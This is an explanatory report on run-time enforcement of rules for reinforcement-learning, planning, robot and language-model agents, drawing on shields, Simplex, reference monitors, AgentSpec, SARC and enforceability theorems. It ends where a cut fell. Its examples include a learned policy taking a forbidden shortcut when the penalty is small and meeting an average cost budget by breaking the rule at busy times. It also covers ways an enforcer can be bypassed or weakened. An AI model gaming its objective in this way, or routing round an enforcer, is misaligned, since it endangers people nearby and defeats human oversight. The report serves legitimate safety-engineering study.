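# Runtime rule enforcement for reinforcement learning, planning and embodied agents

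## Learning agents, planners and rules enforced at run time

Run-time rule enforcement means checking what an artificial agent is about to do and blocking or changing any action that would break a rule. A rule is a requirement on behaviour that is separate from the agent's goal and precise enough for a machine to check. The component that checks the actions sits between the agent and the world. Its name varies by field, so this report uses "enforcer" throughout. Engineers have put enforcers into operating systems and aircraft for decades. More recently, developers have added them to language-model agents that call software tools, so that a program inspects each call before it runs. Rules are harder to enforce on agents that learn by trial and error, search for plans or drive motors, because an action that looks harmless when it starts can lead to a collision seconds later.

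For example, an indoor delivery robot carries parcels around a hospital and must not come within one metre of a person. This rule depends on a predicate, a yes-or-no test, which here is "a person is within one metre". The robot has to compute the predicate from its sensors. It can travel from the mail room to the wards along a long service corridor or take a shortcut through a waiting room. Visitors in the waiting room sit so close to the path that the robot cannot keep its distance, so the hospital has declared the room a forbidden zone.

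### Three ways of choosing an action

In reinforcement learning, the robot tries an action, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it learns which actions bring more reward. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP by a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a function giving the reward for each transition between states. For the robot, a state might record which square of the floor map it occupies, which squares hold people and whether it is carrying a parcel. The actions might be to move one square in one of four directions or to wait.

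What the robot learns is a policy, a function from what it observes to what it does. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, each shrunk by how far off it lies:

$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t,\qquad 0\le\gamma\le 1.$$

A planner, by contrast, uses a model of the building to compare sequences of actions before the robot moves, and outputs one of them as a plan: leave the mail room, take the lift, follow the service corridor, stop at the third ward. The plan covers only the course of events the planner predicted, unlike a policy, which specifies an action for every state. If a bed is blocking the corridor, the planner has to search again. However, an enforcer can read the whole plan before the first step, which is impossible with a policy that picks each action as it comes.

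The controller turns "follow the corridor" into wheel speeds many times a second. Its positions, velocities and commands are real numbers. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write such a system as $\dot{x}=F(x,u)$, where the rate of change of the state $x$ depends on $x$ and on the command $u$, which must stay within what the motors can deliver. An enforcer cannot check every possible command one by one because there are infinitely many.

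One machine can combine a planner that chooses the route, a learned policy that steers between people and a controller that drives the wheels. An embodied agent is any agent whose actions move a physical or simulated body.

### A penalty, a budget and a refusal

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article, groups methods for making a learning agent safer into three types: shaping the reward, adding a second function that counts costs, and blocking unsafe actions at run time. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use two broader categories, methods that put safety into the learning objective and external mechanisms that change the agent's actions.

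Suppose the shortcut earns the robot 10 extra points because the parcel arrives sooner, and entering the forbidden waiting room incurs a penalty of 8. The shortcut then yields 2 points more than the service corridor, so the best policy crosses the waiting room on every delivery. This happens without any malfunction, because the penalty is smaller than the gain from the shortcut.

Raising the penalty to 12 fixes this case. But suppose the robot is penalised only when it comes within a metre of someone, which happens on one crossing in ten. The expected penalty is then 1.2, so the shortcut is worth taking again, with a net value of 8.8. To prevent this, the penalty would have to exceed 100, or in general $10/p$, where $p$ is the chance of a breach per crossing. Nobody knows $p$ before the robot has made some crossings. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism more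 generally in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that the right penalty weights depend on the transition probabilities of the MDP, which the learner does not have.

In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated drone had to deliver a package between buildings while wind occasionally pushed it off course. Without an enforcer, the learner settled on the shortest and narrowest path, which carried a relatively high risk of hitting a building, even though it received a negative reward for crashing.

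If the robot can always obey a flat ban in a finite model, a large enough penalty makes obedience the best policy in theory. For other requirements, no penalty does this. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove this with a small example, adapted here to the robot. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of two collection points and as much of the rest as possible in the hallway between them. From the hallway, it has to move to one of the points; from a point, it can stay or return to the hallway. Tossing a fair coin at every choice solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place. A designer trying to get this behaviour from fixed rewards could start by giving 1 point for each step in the hallway.

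- If one collection point pays more than the other, the best policy never visits the poorer one.
- If both pay the same and more than 1, the robot parks at one of them for good.
- If both pay the same and less than 1, it never lingers, spends half its time in the hallway and has at most a quarter left for each point on an even split.
- If everything pays exactly 1, all policies score alike and the reward gives no reason to learn the right one.

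They address this by continually adjusting the weights while the agent runs. This ensures the required shares of time in the long run, but does not determine what happens at any particular step.

A budget replaces the price with a limit. In a constrained MDP the designer defines a cost, say 1 for a delivery that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and asks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a bound $d$:

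$$\text{maximise }\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{reward}]\ \text{ while keeping }\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}]\le d.$$

With $d=0.05$ and the penalty removed, the best policy takes the shortcut on one delivery in twenty and collects an extra half point on average. It uses the whole budget because unused budget earns nothing, so it meets the training constraint exactly. At 200 deliveries a day, the robot still crosses a room it should never enter about ten times a day.

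The average also doesn't show when the breaches happen. Suppose 95 deliveries in every 100 happen at quiet times and 5 during visiting hours, when the service corridor is jammed and the shortcut is most useful. A policy that behaves perfectly at quiet times but drives through the crowd on all 5 visiting-hours deliveries also scores 0.05. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) describes the same pattern in military flights, where a policy can satisfy the average by never breaking the constraint in easy scenarios and breaking it often in a hard one. A separate limit for each scenario prevents this, although a 5 per cent limit would still let the robot drive through the crowd on one visiting-hours delivery in twenty.

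Many constrained MDPs also discount costs as they discount rewards, which Goodall and Belardinelli count among the method's weaknesses. With $\gamma=0.99$, a breach at step 500 has less than a hundredth of the weight of a breach at the start, even though the harm to the person affected would be about the same.

The ordinary constrained MDP limits only the expected cost, but researchers have developed stricter versions. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a variant with a hard limit on the cost of every move, and *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) constrains the worst cost within each run. These constraints are much closer to what the hospital means by its rule. The agent still has to learn to satisfy them, however, so the survey separates methods that are safe once learning has converged from methods that are also safe during training.

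An enforcer intervenes on individual actions and leaves the agent's objective unchanged. When the robot reaches the waiting-room door and its policy proposes to go in, the enforcer blocks the move, and the robot waits or turns back to the service corridor. The check doesn't use the reward, so the result is the same whether the shortcut earns 10 points or 10,000. It also applies to each delivery rather than to an average, so the enforcer blocks the move on the first delivery just as it does on the two-hundredth. Hobbs and colleagues describe the mechanism as a function that takes the current state and the desired command and returns the command that reaches the motors. The returned command must keep the system within its constraints and, as long as it does, stay as close as possible to the desired one.

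Preventing breaches takes more knowledge than penalising or budgeting them, because an enforcer has to recognise a breach before it happens rather than count it afterwards. This is easy for a closed room on a map, but for a visitor about to step out of a lift it requires a model of how people and the robot move. Goodall and Belardinelli observe that, for this reason, classical shields (enforcers that designers compute from a finite model of the surroundings) suit only known environments or simple requirements. The enforcer must also refuse an action while the robot still has time to stop.

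A system can also combine these approaches. A penalty can teach the robot to stop trying to enter the waiting room, while the enforcer handles any remaining attempts. Hobbs and colleagues warn against relying on the enforcer alone. They intend it to add confidence in a system whose main controller already warrants some confidence.

### Where run-time enforcement comes from

An early version of this idea appeared in computer security. The US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one machine, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the threat of a malicious user who is authorized to log in. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements: nobody can tamper with the mechanism, the system always invokes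 it, and it is small enough to be analyzed and tested completely. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, was too large to meet the third requirement, with 200,000 or 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. The requirements apply almost unchanged in the hospital. A maintenance mode that sends commands to the wheels without passing them through the enforcer violates the second requirement, however good the enforcer is.

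Aviation and control engineers adopted a similar design for a different reason, which is that the best controller is often too complicated to verify. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 flies on sophisticated control software but also runs a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design. The Simplex architecture generalises this approach. It pairs a high-performance controller that is not fully verified with a simple, trusted fallback controller, and switches to the fallback while recovery is still certain.

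The main controller can even be a human. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic system, installed less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not have to determine why the pilot had stopped flying. This independence from the main controller's workings also makes the design attractive for neural networks, because engineers verify the enforcer once and need not repeat the work each time someone retrains the network. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the pairing from control to perception, where a learned component and a safety component cooperate.

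Research on multi-agent systems, in which many programs with different owners interact, approached rule enforcement as a question about norms. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, credit Jones and Sergot with introducing the field to the distinction between regimentation, which makes agents unable to violate a constraint, and regulation, under which agents could violate it but choose not to. Regulation usually needs sanctions, which *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) treats essentially as fines. The penalty of 8 that the robot incurred for entering the waiting room is such a fine. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, study regimentation using a guard, a function that takes the history so far and returns the next states the system may enter. They require that the guard permit only runs that obey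 the norm, rule out no behaviour that obeys it, and always leave the system a next step. They also show that for some norms, no guard can meet all three requirements.

Noriega and colleagues point out that a system can make it impossible to break a rule only when it controls the actions involved. A bank can make it impossible to overdraw an account, because the account exists inside its own computers, but it can only forbid a customer to write a cheque for more than the balance. This limit matters more for robots than for software. The hospital's enforcer can stop the robot from driving within a metre of a visitor, but it can't stop a visitor from walking that close to a stationary robot.

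Alshiekh and colleagues brought this kind of enforcement into reinforcement learning in 2017. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) draw on the Simplex design and the work on norms for a layer that governs embodied agents from outside. They point out that, unlike a blocked message, a dropped object or a collision has lasting effects. In their simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions, but when conditions drifted during an action, unsafe execution continued in 22.2 per cent of cases.

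A rule for a tool-calling agent has to be adapted before it can be used in a robot, partly because stopping an action at the start is different from keeping it safe to the end. For the hospital, adapting the rule means deciding what counts as an action, how often to check, and what the robot does after a refusal. Some of the rule's assumptions will fail in the robot, such as that the enforcer sees the true situation or that doing nothing is always safe. Before the robot shares a corridor with patients, the hospital will also want to know how to show that enforcement holds, whether by proof, testing or operating records.

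## What a rule written for a language agent takes for granted

A language-model agent that calls tools works in a loop. The model proposes a call, a program runs it, and the result goes back to the model before its next proposal. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) introduced a small language for writing rules that an enforcer checks inside this loop. They built it for LangChain, a widely used software framework for such agents, and then tried the same rule format on a simulated household robot and a simulated self-driving car.

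### Trigger, check and enforcement

An AgentSpec rule has three working parts: a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is the event that activates the rule: the agent is about to act, the observed state has changed, or the agent has finished its task. The check is a list of predicates, each written as a short program. If all of them return true, the enforcer carries out the enforcement.

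Suppose a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob. In the example that Wang and colleagues give, the trigger is a transfer, the predicate is "the recipient is not a family member", and the enforcement is to ask the user. A payment to the user's son Bob goes through at once, while a payment to a new colleague called Bob waits for confirmation. The rule's author can choose among four enforcements:

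- Stop: the enforcer ends the agent's task.
- Ask the user: the action goes ahead only if the user agrees.
- Self-examination: the enforcer reports the broken rule to the language model, which plans a different action.
- Preset action: the enforcer runs an action that the author chose in advance.

### Tests on a household robot and a car

The household tasks came from *SafeAgentBench* (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated home. It pairs hazardous instructions with safe counterparts, such as pouring water onto a laptop and pouring it onto a houseplant. The agent's plan is a list of named steps: find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop, pour. Wang and colleagues wrote 12 rules by hand for 250 hazardous cases. One rule covered 96 of those cases by stopping the agent from pouring onto anything that isn't on a list of objects allowed to get wet.

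With the rules on, the agent completed none of the hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories. Without them, its completion rate ranged from zero for liquid damage to 78.57 per cent for breaking and dropping things. Success on safe tasks fell from 58.62 per cent without the rules to 54.26 per cent with them.

These rules fitted the benchmark closely because their authors wrote them from its descriptions of the risks. *RoboSafe* (2025), which presents a rival system, tested AgentSpec on the same benchmark with three planners built on the language model GPT-4o and found that it gave much weaker protection.

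| Test | Hazardous tasks completed without rules | With AgentSpec | Safe tasks completed without rules | With AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0–78.57%, by category | 0% | 58.62% | 54.26% |
| *RoboSafe*, mean of three planners | 84.11% | 66.22% | 96.22% | 91.22% |

The two tests used different agents and probably different rules, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to the mechanism alone. The most likely explanation is missing rules, because the enforcer lets through any hazard that no rule covers. Success on safe tasks fell by a similar amount in both tests, four to five percentage points.

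Language models can also write the rules, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1, a model since superseded, a tenth of the hazardous household cases as examples. They report 95.56 per cent precision and 70.96 per cent recall for the rules it wrote. If those terms have their usual meanings, nearly everything the rules flagged was hazardous, but they missed almost three in ten hazards. The article also describes the first figure as the share of risky cases stopped, which would be a better result. One rule banned all pouring, which prevented the robot from watering a plant.

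The driving experiments used Apollo, an open-source driving system in which one module perceives the road, another plans a path and a third controls the vehicle. In eight scenarios, Apollo had broken a traffic law, collided or got stuck. Here the rules changed the planner's settings rather than blocking single actions. When a vehicle ahead came closer than 10 metres, for instance, the enforcer set the planner's distances to 10 metres for following, 15 for yielding and 20 for overtaking, and the planner used them to compute its next path.

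Every run complied in all eight scenarios. However, the rules came from *FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to study records of such violations and write rules to repair them. The perfect score therefore shows that AgentSpec can express these rules, but it is little evidence of how they would perform on other roads. When o1 wrote rules from the traffic laws alone, without examples, they prevented violations in 5 of the 8 scenarios. Two failures involved traffic lights. In the third, the rule limited speed in fog and rain, but only in the fast lane. The collision rule o1 wrote was successful but crude, making the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

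The driving vocabulary comes from *μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024), an older rule language designed to let passengers adjust how a car drives. A μDrive rule can end with an exit event. It might lower the cruising speed at a junction and keep it low until the car has left. The designers added exit events because a situation on the road rarely resolves in a single time step. AgentSpec's grammar has no exit clause, so an author who changes a setting needs another rule to change it back. A rule about a bank transfer doesn't need an exit clause, because it has nothing left to do once the user answers.

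### Checks at several points, and over the whole path

AgentSpec mostly checks an action before it runs. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) spreads the checks over the agent's loop. A gate tests each action before it starts, a monitor watches while it runs, and an auditor compares the situation before and after. Any of the three can pass a case to a human through an escalation router. Rules that must never be broken belong at the gate, if the current state and the proposed action are enough to decide them. The monitor handles quantities that build up during an action, such as its running cost. The auditor cannot stop the action just completed, but it can prevent the next one.

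Besanson tested this design on a simulated purchasing agent that placed 1,000 orders per run and needed approval for any order above €50,000. When orders were checked only afterwards, an average of 26.8 forbidden orders per run went through. With SARC, none did. A plain test in the workflow code also stopped them all, so the improvement comes from checking beforehand rather than from SARC as a whole. These results assume perfect checks. When Besanson made the predicates miss 10 per cent of violations and the enforcement fail 5 per cent of the time, 3.66 forbidden orders per run went through.

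In the hospital, the gate could check whether a ward admits robots at this hour. It can't check the distance rule, because the people the robot will meet may not have entered the corridor yet. The monitor has to check that rule instead. SARC allows this for hard rules when an action produces its effects gradually, as robot actions normally do and tool calls only occasionally do.

Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier. Reading a database is harmless and so is sending an email, but an agent that reads confidential records and then writes to an outside address may be leaking them. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) therefore define a rule over the whole path so far. For rule $j$, a function

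$$q_j(A,P,s,\Sigma)\in[0,1]$$

gives the probability that the proposed step $s$ would break the rule, given the agent $A$, its path $P$ up to now and a shared record $\Sigma$ of what all the agents have done. An ordinary list of permissions is the special case that ignores $P$ and $\Sigma$. The enforcer doesn't have to reread the path each time. It can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read.

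Rules of this kind suit the delivery robot well. The rule "After visiting the isolation ward, disinfect before entering any other ward" requires the enforcer to remember one yes-or-no value. But Kaptein and colleagues assume that a path is a finite sequence of separate steps and that each step relevant to a rule is individually visible.

### The distance rule on the delivery robot

A direct translation of the hospital's distance rule into AgentSpec's format would look like this:

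```
rule @keep_distance
trigger move
check person_within(1.0)
enforce stop
end
```

Before the robot moves, the enforcer checks whether a person is within one metre and, if so, stops the robot. This would work if five things were true of the robot, as they are of the agent sending money to Bob: its actions come one at a time and have names, nothing changes while an action awaits approval, it can read a refusal and respond, stopping ends the danger, and the predicate looks up a known fact. None of these can be relied on in a hospital corridor. For example, a stopped robot can block a fire door, and whether a person is within one metre has to be estimated from sensors rather than looked up, as a name in a list of relatives can be. *HomeGuard* (2026) adds that in cluttered surroundings nobody can write all the necessary predicates by hand.

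### Actions that come singly and with names

When a language agent sends an email, the call includes the tool's name, the recipient and the text. An enforcer can match the name and inspect the rest. For a robot, the designer first has to decide what counts as an action.

The planner outputs a named action, "go to ward 3", that takes four minutes to carry out. A check at the start is not enough, because people may enter the corridor later. The controller issues 20 commands a second, so the same trip consists of 4,800 commands, each a pair of wheel speeds. No pair of speeds by itself means "approach a person". Half a metre per second on both wheels, for example, is harmless in an empty corridor but dangerous in front of a wheelchair. The predicate therefore has to use the command and everyone's position and velocity to test where the robot will be a moment later.

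AgentSpec's state-change trigger doesn't depend on a named action, but it fires at nearly every sensor reading, because the robot's position is a real number and almost every reading differs from the last. The rule therefore becomes a periodic test, and how often it runs affects safety. At one metre per second, the robot travels 5 centimetres between checks if the enforcer runs 20 times a second, and the whole one-metre margin if the enforcer runs once a second.

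Evaluation speed need not be an obstacle. Wang and colleagues found that evaluating their household agent's predicates took 1.11 milliseconds, while an average run of the agent took 9.82 seconds. An evaluation that short would fit into the 50 milliseconds between two of the robot's commands, but the measurement doesn't include the time needed to find people in a camera image.

Robots also do several things at once. Suppose this one extends its parcel tray while driving past a seated person. Its path stays 1.2 metres from the person, and extending the tray is harmless when the robot is parked in an empty bay, but doing both at once brings the tray within a metre of the person. An enforcer that checks the wheels and the tray separately would approve both actions, so the enforcer has to check the combined command.

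An enforcer that changes the planner's settings, as in the driving experiment, does not have to name a dangerous action. It could set the robot's planner to keep 1.5 metres from people whenever they are near. This works only for an agent that has such a setting. A neural network that turns camera images directly into wheel speeds has no distance setting to adjust. The planner must also treat the setting as a limit. If it weighs clearance against delay, the rule has become a penalty again, and the robot will pass closer to people when a parcel is urgent enough.

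### A world that waits for an approval

While the user decides about Bob, the money stays in the account. Besanson states the underlying condition as a reversibility window, the time within which people can still undo an action without the cost growing. In one of his examples, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager to respond, and the system denies it if the manager doesn't. Denial is a safe default because nothing changes if the order isn't sent.

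Now suppose the robot is driving at 1 metre per second towards a visitor who is walking towards it at 1.4. They are six metres apart when the enforcer asks an operator whether to continue. The gap shrinks to one metre after

$$\frac{6-1}{1+1.4}\approx 2.1\ \text{seconds}.$$

The operator would have to notice the request, look at the corridor and answer within that time. Denying the request by default isn't enough either, because the robot is already moving and still needs a command for its wheels.

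Operators also have other requests to deal with. Besanson models them as a queue with random arrivals and random handling times. For a single operator who can handle $\mu$ requests an hour, when $\lambda$ arrive, his formula reduces to an average wait of

$$W=\frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu-\lambda)}.$$

If ten robots each send six requests an hour and the operator can handle 80 an hour, a request waits 135 seconds on average before the operator looks at it. If the robots together send 75 requests an hour instead of 60, the average wait grows to more than 11 minutes. So a cautious rule that asks more often can make each answer less useful. Kaptein and colleagues add that a reviewer facing a mass of context under time pressure may simply approve the request.

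An approval can also be out of date by the time the agent acts. SARC sends an action through the gate again if the operator alters it, but an action approved unchanged relies on the gate checks it passed before the wait. That is reasonable for a purchase order, whose amount stays the same. But the robot's enforcer would have to repeat the distance check just before departure, because the corridor the operator approved may have filled with people.

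Approvals still work when the robot can wait somewhere safe, such as outside an isolation ward until a nurse lets it in. Qin and colleagues note, however, that embodied tasks often cannot pause safely unless the system explicitly preserves their state. A robot that is halfway into a lift, for example, is badly placed to stop and wait for an operator's answer.

### An agent that reads a refusal

Self-examination relies on the agent's ability to understand what went wrong. The enforcer adds the broken rule to the language model's prompt, and the model tries to find another way to complete the task. Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses this ability more systematically. It checks rules about order, such as authenticating a customer before opening their records. When a proposed tool call would break a rule,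 the language model generates new calls until one complies or the system reaches its limit of attempts.

On simulated customer-service tasks, agents built on freely downloadable models obeyed the rules in 37.79 per cent of cases without an enforcer, 82.27 per cent with AgentSpec and 100 per cent with Agent-C. Enforcement also helped agents complete tasks. An agent built on one of these models, Qwen3-32B, completed 25.52 per cent of retail tasks within the rules without an enforcer, 37.39 per cent with AgentSpec and 53.31 per cent with Agent-C. Agent-C blocks the wrong call and steers the model towards the right one, such as authenticating the customer first.

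A learned policy usually does not observe refusals, so it cannot do this unless its designers provide for it. Suppose the robot stands before the forbidden waiting room and its policy returns "forward". The enforcer blocks the command, so the robot stays put and its next observation, a twentieth of a second later, is the same. The policy returns "forward" again, and the enforcer blocks it again. After a minute the log holds 1,200 refusals and the parcel has not moved. A policy that chooses partly at random may eventually try something else, but training has usually made the alternatives rare.

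Designers can add the refusal to the policy's observations and train the policy to respond. A route-search planner can't use a sentence explaining the rule, but if the enforcer marks the waiting-room door as closed on the map, the planner can search again and find the service corridor. For a controller, the enforcer has to supply a replacement command, as in the run-time assurance function that Hobbs and colleagues describe.

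A language model would be too slow to check each doubtful wheel command. Besanson estimates that a call to a strong model takes tens of seconds and advises against run-time checks that need one. This robot executes hundreds of commands in that time. Of AgentSpec's four enforcements, the preset action transfers most directly because it doesn't need a response from an operator or the agent. On a robot, this is a fallback controller, as in the Simplex architecture.

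### What carries over unchanged

Whether the agent proposes an email or a pair of wheel speeds, the enforcer intercepts the proposal at the same point, and Anderson's requirement that nothing may bypass the enforcer still applies. Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass their layer, and in their simulation logs no request reached execution without passing both of the layer's checks. But the proof assumes that the robot accepts commands only through that layer. On a real robot, engineers have to establish this by tracing every connection to the motors.

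The rule also remains separate from the agent. The hospital can change the distance in the rule from one metre to one and a half without retraining the policy, or replace the policy without rewriting the rule. Qin and colleagues use this separation to apply different rules to the same skill in different places, so a robot may use a skill freely in simulation but need approval to use it around people.

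Decision logs also carry over from language agents to robots. Kaptein and colleagues require rules to be deterministic, so that an auditor who has the recorded inputs can recompute each decision. Besanson wrote a program that compares a log with the declared rules and reports any check that is missing or in the wrong place. It needs no access to the model behind the agent, so it would work just as well for a neural network that steers a robot. The robot's log would be larger, because 20 decisions a second add up to 576,000 in an eight-hour shift. Each entry should include the estimated distances as well as the verdict, because an auditor can't recompute the verdict without them.

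### A language model that plans with named skills

Some robots fit the original assumptions much better. A language model that plans the deliveries might choose from skills called "go to", "open door" and "hand over parcel", while ordinary control software carries each one out. The actions then have names and come one at a time. Between skills the robot can usually stand still and wait for an answer, and the model can read a refusal and choose another skill. A rule that forbids "go to waiting room", or requires a nurse's approval before "open door" at the isolation ward, transfers almost word for word.

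Qin and colleagues design their layer for agents of this kind. Each skill comes with a description of the conditions and permissions it needs, its risk level and whether the robot can reverse it. Before the skill starts, the layer allows it, modifies it, denies it or passes it to a human. *RoboSafe* covers rules about order in a similar setting, for example that the robot must turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the agent doesn't do this, the enforcer inserts the missing step, then lets the original plan continue.

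Even here, the rules have to cover the right hazards. In the *RoboSafe* tests, planners given long household tasks with such ordering requirements produced safe plans 10 per cent of the time without an enforcer, about 9 per cent with AgentSpec and 36.67 per cent with RoboSafe.

Named skills help least with the one-metre rule. "Go to ward 3" may satisfy every condition when it starts, but the visitor may step out of the lift two minutes later. The language model is not choosing anything at that moment, so an enforcer that checks only its choices cannot intervene. The distance rule needs a second enforcer inside the skill, where the commands are wheel speeds again.

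## Which rules an enforcer can uphold

An enforcer inside the driving skill monitors every wheel command, but it can't uphold every rule the hospital might write. The rule "never come within one metre of a person" is permanently broken the first time the robot gets too close. But there is no moment at which "deliver every parcel eventually" is broken, because a late parcel might still arrive.

### Safety and liveness

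To make this difference exact, computer scientists treat a rule as a set of runs. A run is a complete sequence of events, usually an infinite one, and it obeys the rule if it belongs to the set $P$. Let $\sigma_{\le n}$ be the first $n$ events of a run $\sigma$. The rule is a safety property if

$$\sigma\notin P\;\Rightarrow\;\exists n\;\forall\tau:\ \sigma_{\le n}\,\tau\notin P.$$

In words, every run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that no continuation $\tau$ can repair. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, credit this definition to Alpern and Schneider. A liveness property is a rule for which every finite beginning $u$ can still turn out well:

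$$\forall u\;\exists\tau:\ u\,\tau\in P.$$

The distance rule is a safety property because once the gap falls below one metre, nothing that happens later can repair the violation. "After visiting the isolation ward, disinfect before entering any other ward" is also a safety property. "Deliver every parcel eventually" is a liveness property. Many everyday requirements combine the two kinds, such as delivering every parcel eventually without ever coming within a metre of anyone.

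### Soundness and transparency

An enforcer is sound if it prevents every breach, whatever the agent proposes, and transparent if it leaves compliant behaviour alone. Either property is easy to achieve without the other. An enforcer that keeps the robot switched off is sound for the distance rule, and one that approves every proposal is transparent. The guards that Alechina and colleagues studied had to have both properties.

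Under the strictest definition of transparency, an enforcer may not block, change or delay any action in a compliant run. A robot's enforcer will rarely meet this standard. If it adds a 20-centimetre margin for sensor error, for example, it also stops the robot from passing people at 1.1 metres, which the rule permits. Permissiveness, which measures how much rule-abiding behaviour an enforcer leaves untouched, is therefore more useful for robots than a yes-or-no test of transparency.

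### Stopping a program and holding its actions back

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied enforcers that watch a program's steps and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor work this way. Schneider derived three limits from the way such a monitor operates:

- It watches one run, so the rule must be able to judge each run by itself.
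- It can't see the future, so it must stop a run that is in breach now, even if a later event would have put things right.
- It must reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

Every rule that fits within these limits is a safety property, so an execution monitor can't enforce anything else.

An enforcer that judges single runs cannot enforce the budget of a constrained MDP. "The expected share of deliveries that cross the waiting room is at most 5 per cent" describes an average over possible runs, so no single run can break it. The hospital could instead enforce "at most ten crossings a day", a safety property that needs only a counter. As Schneider points out, a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one, but it may stop runs that the weaker rule allows, and in the extreme case it forbids everything.

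Edit automata are a later and more powerful model. They can suppress an action, insert one, or hold one back and release it later. This lets them enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton keeps each payment in a buffer and releases it only when the program issues the confirmation.

Holding back actions until they satisfy a rule rarely works for a robot that chooses its actions one at a time. Suppose the robot must eventually leave any lift it enters, and the enforcer holds back "drive in" until the policy issues "drive out". The policy chooses each command from what it observes, so it never issues "drive out" while the robot is still in the corridor. A planner's output is easier to hold back because the enforcer can keep the whole plan until it has found an exit step after every entry step,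 although this doesn't guarantee that the lift doors will open.

### Theorem 1 of *What Can Be Enforced?*

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out the exact limit for language-model agents whose tool calls nobody can undo. He calls the enforcer a gate, and his first theorem rests on these premises:

- The rule is a set of infinite sequences of actions, and at least one sequence obeys it.
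- The gate allows, blocks or replaces each action before it takes effect. Afterwards, nobody can take the action back.
- The gate knows which actions have taken effect, what the agent proposes now, and the true answers to a fixed list of predicates. Ray treats predicates that can be wrong separately.
- The gate is a deterministic machine with limited memory. It can store a fixed number of values and keep counters, such as the total sent to each recipient.
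- A blocked action has no effect on the outside world.
- The gate must be sound and, in the strictest sense, transparent.

Under these premises, a gate can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which finite sequences can still be continued in a way that satisfies the rule.

One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate tracks the sequence so far and blocks exactly the actions that would make the sequence irreparable. A blocked action leaves the sequence unchanged, so the rule is never broken, and the gate never blocks a compliant agent.

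Conversely, a gate can't enforce a rule that isn't a safety property. For any such rule, some run $x$ breaks the rule even though every finite beginning of $x$ has a compliant continuation. If the agent proposes the actions of $x$ in order, the actions proposed so far could always begin a compliant run, so transparency requires the gate to allow each one. The gate therefore allows all of $x$, which breaks the rule, so the gate isn't sound. Ray shows that the same argument applies to a gate that decides partly at random.

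His example is the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed". If the gate allows the first payment, the agent may never confirm it. If the gate blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that would have confirmed it. Replacing the payment with a different action also alters a compliant run, and an equivalent payment may still never be confirmed. An edit automaton avoids these problems only by delaying the payment. But a gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

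### A blocked robot keeps moving

Ray assumes that blocking is a safe default as long as the rule has not yet been broken, which is reasonable for an unsent email. He states that the theorem leaves out delays, retries and other consequences of a block, and he uses a different model when those consequences affect what the agent proposes next.

For a moving robot the premise is false. Suppose the robot is driving at 1 metre per second towards a visitor who is standing 1.8 metres away, and its brakes slow it by 0.5 metres per second every second. The rule is intact, and the enforcer blocks the next "forward" command. If the motors hold their last speed until a new command arrives, the robot crosses the one-metre line 0.8 seconds later. Replacing the command with "brake" comes too late as well, because the stopping distance is

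$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{1^2}{2\times 0.5}=1\ \text{metre},$$

and the robot has only 0.8 metres left. It stops 80 centimetres from the visitor. To keep the rule, the enforcer had to start braking at least two metres away, when nothing looked wrong.

The failure affects only half of the theorem. The proof that a gate can enforce only safety properties doesn't depend on what happens when the gate blocks a command, so it also applies to robots wherever they can physically continue without breaking the rule. But the method for building the gate does depend on what a block does. If an enforcer waits for the first forbidden step, every available command, including no command at all, may lead to a breach. The enforcer therefore has to keep the robot in the safe set, which contains the states from which the robot can act so that it never breaks the rule.

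### Events an enforcer can prevent and events it can only observe

Schneider had already noted that some safety properties have no monitor. Basin and colleagues explain why by separating events that the enforcer can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock.

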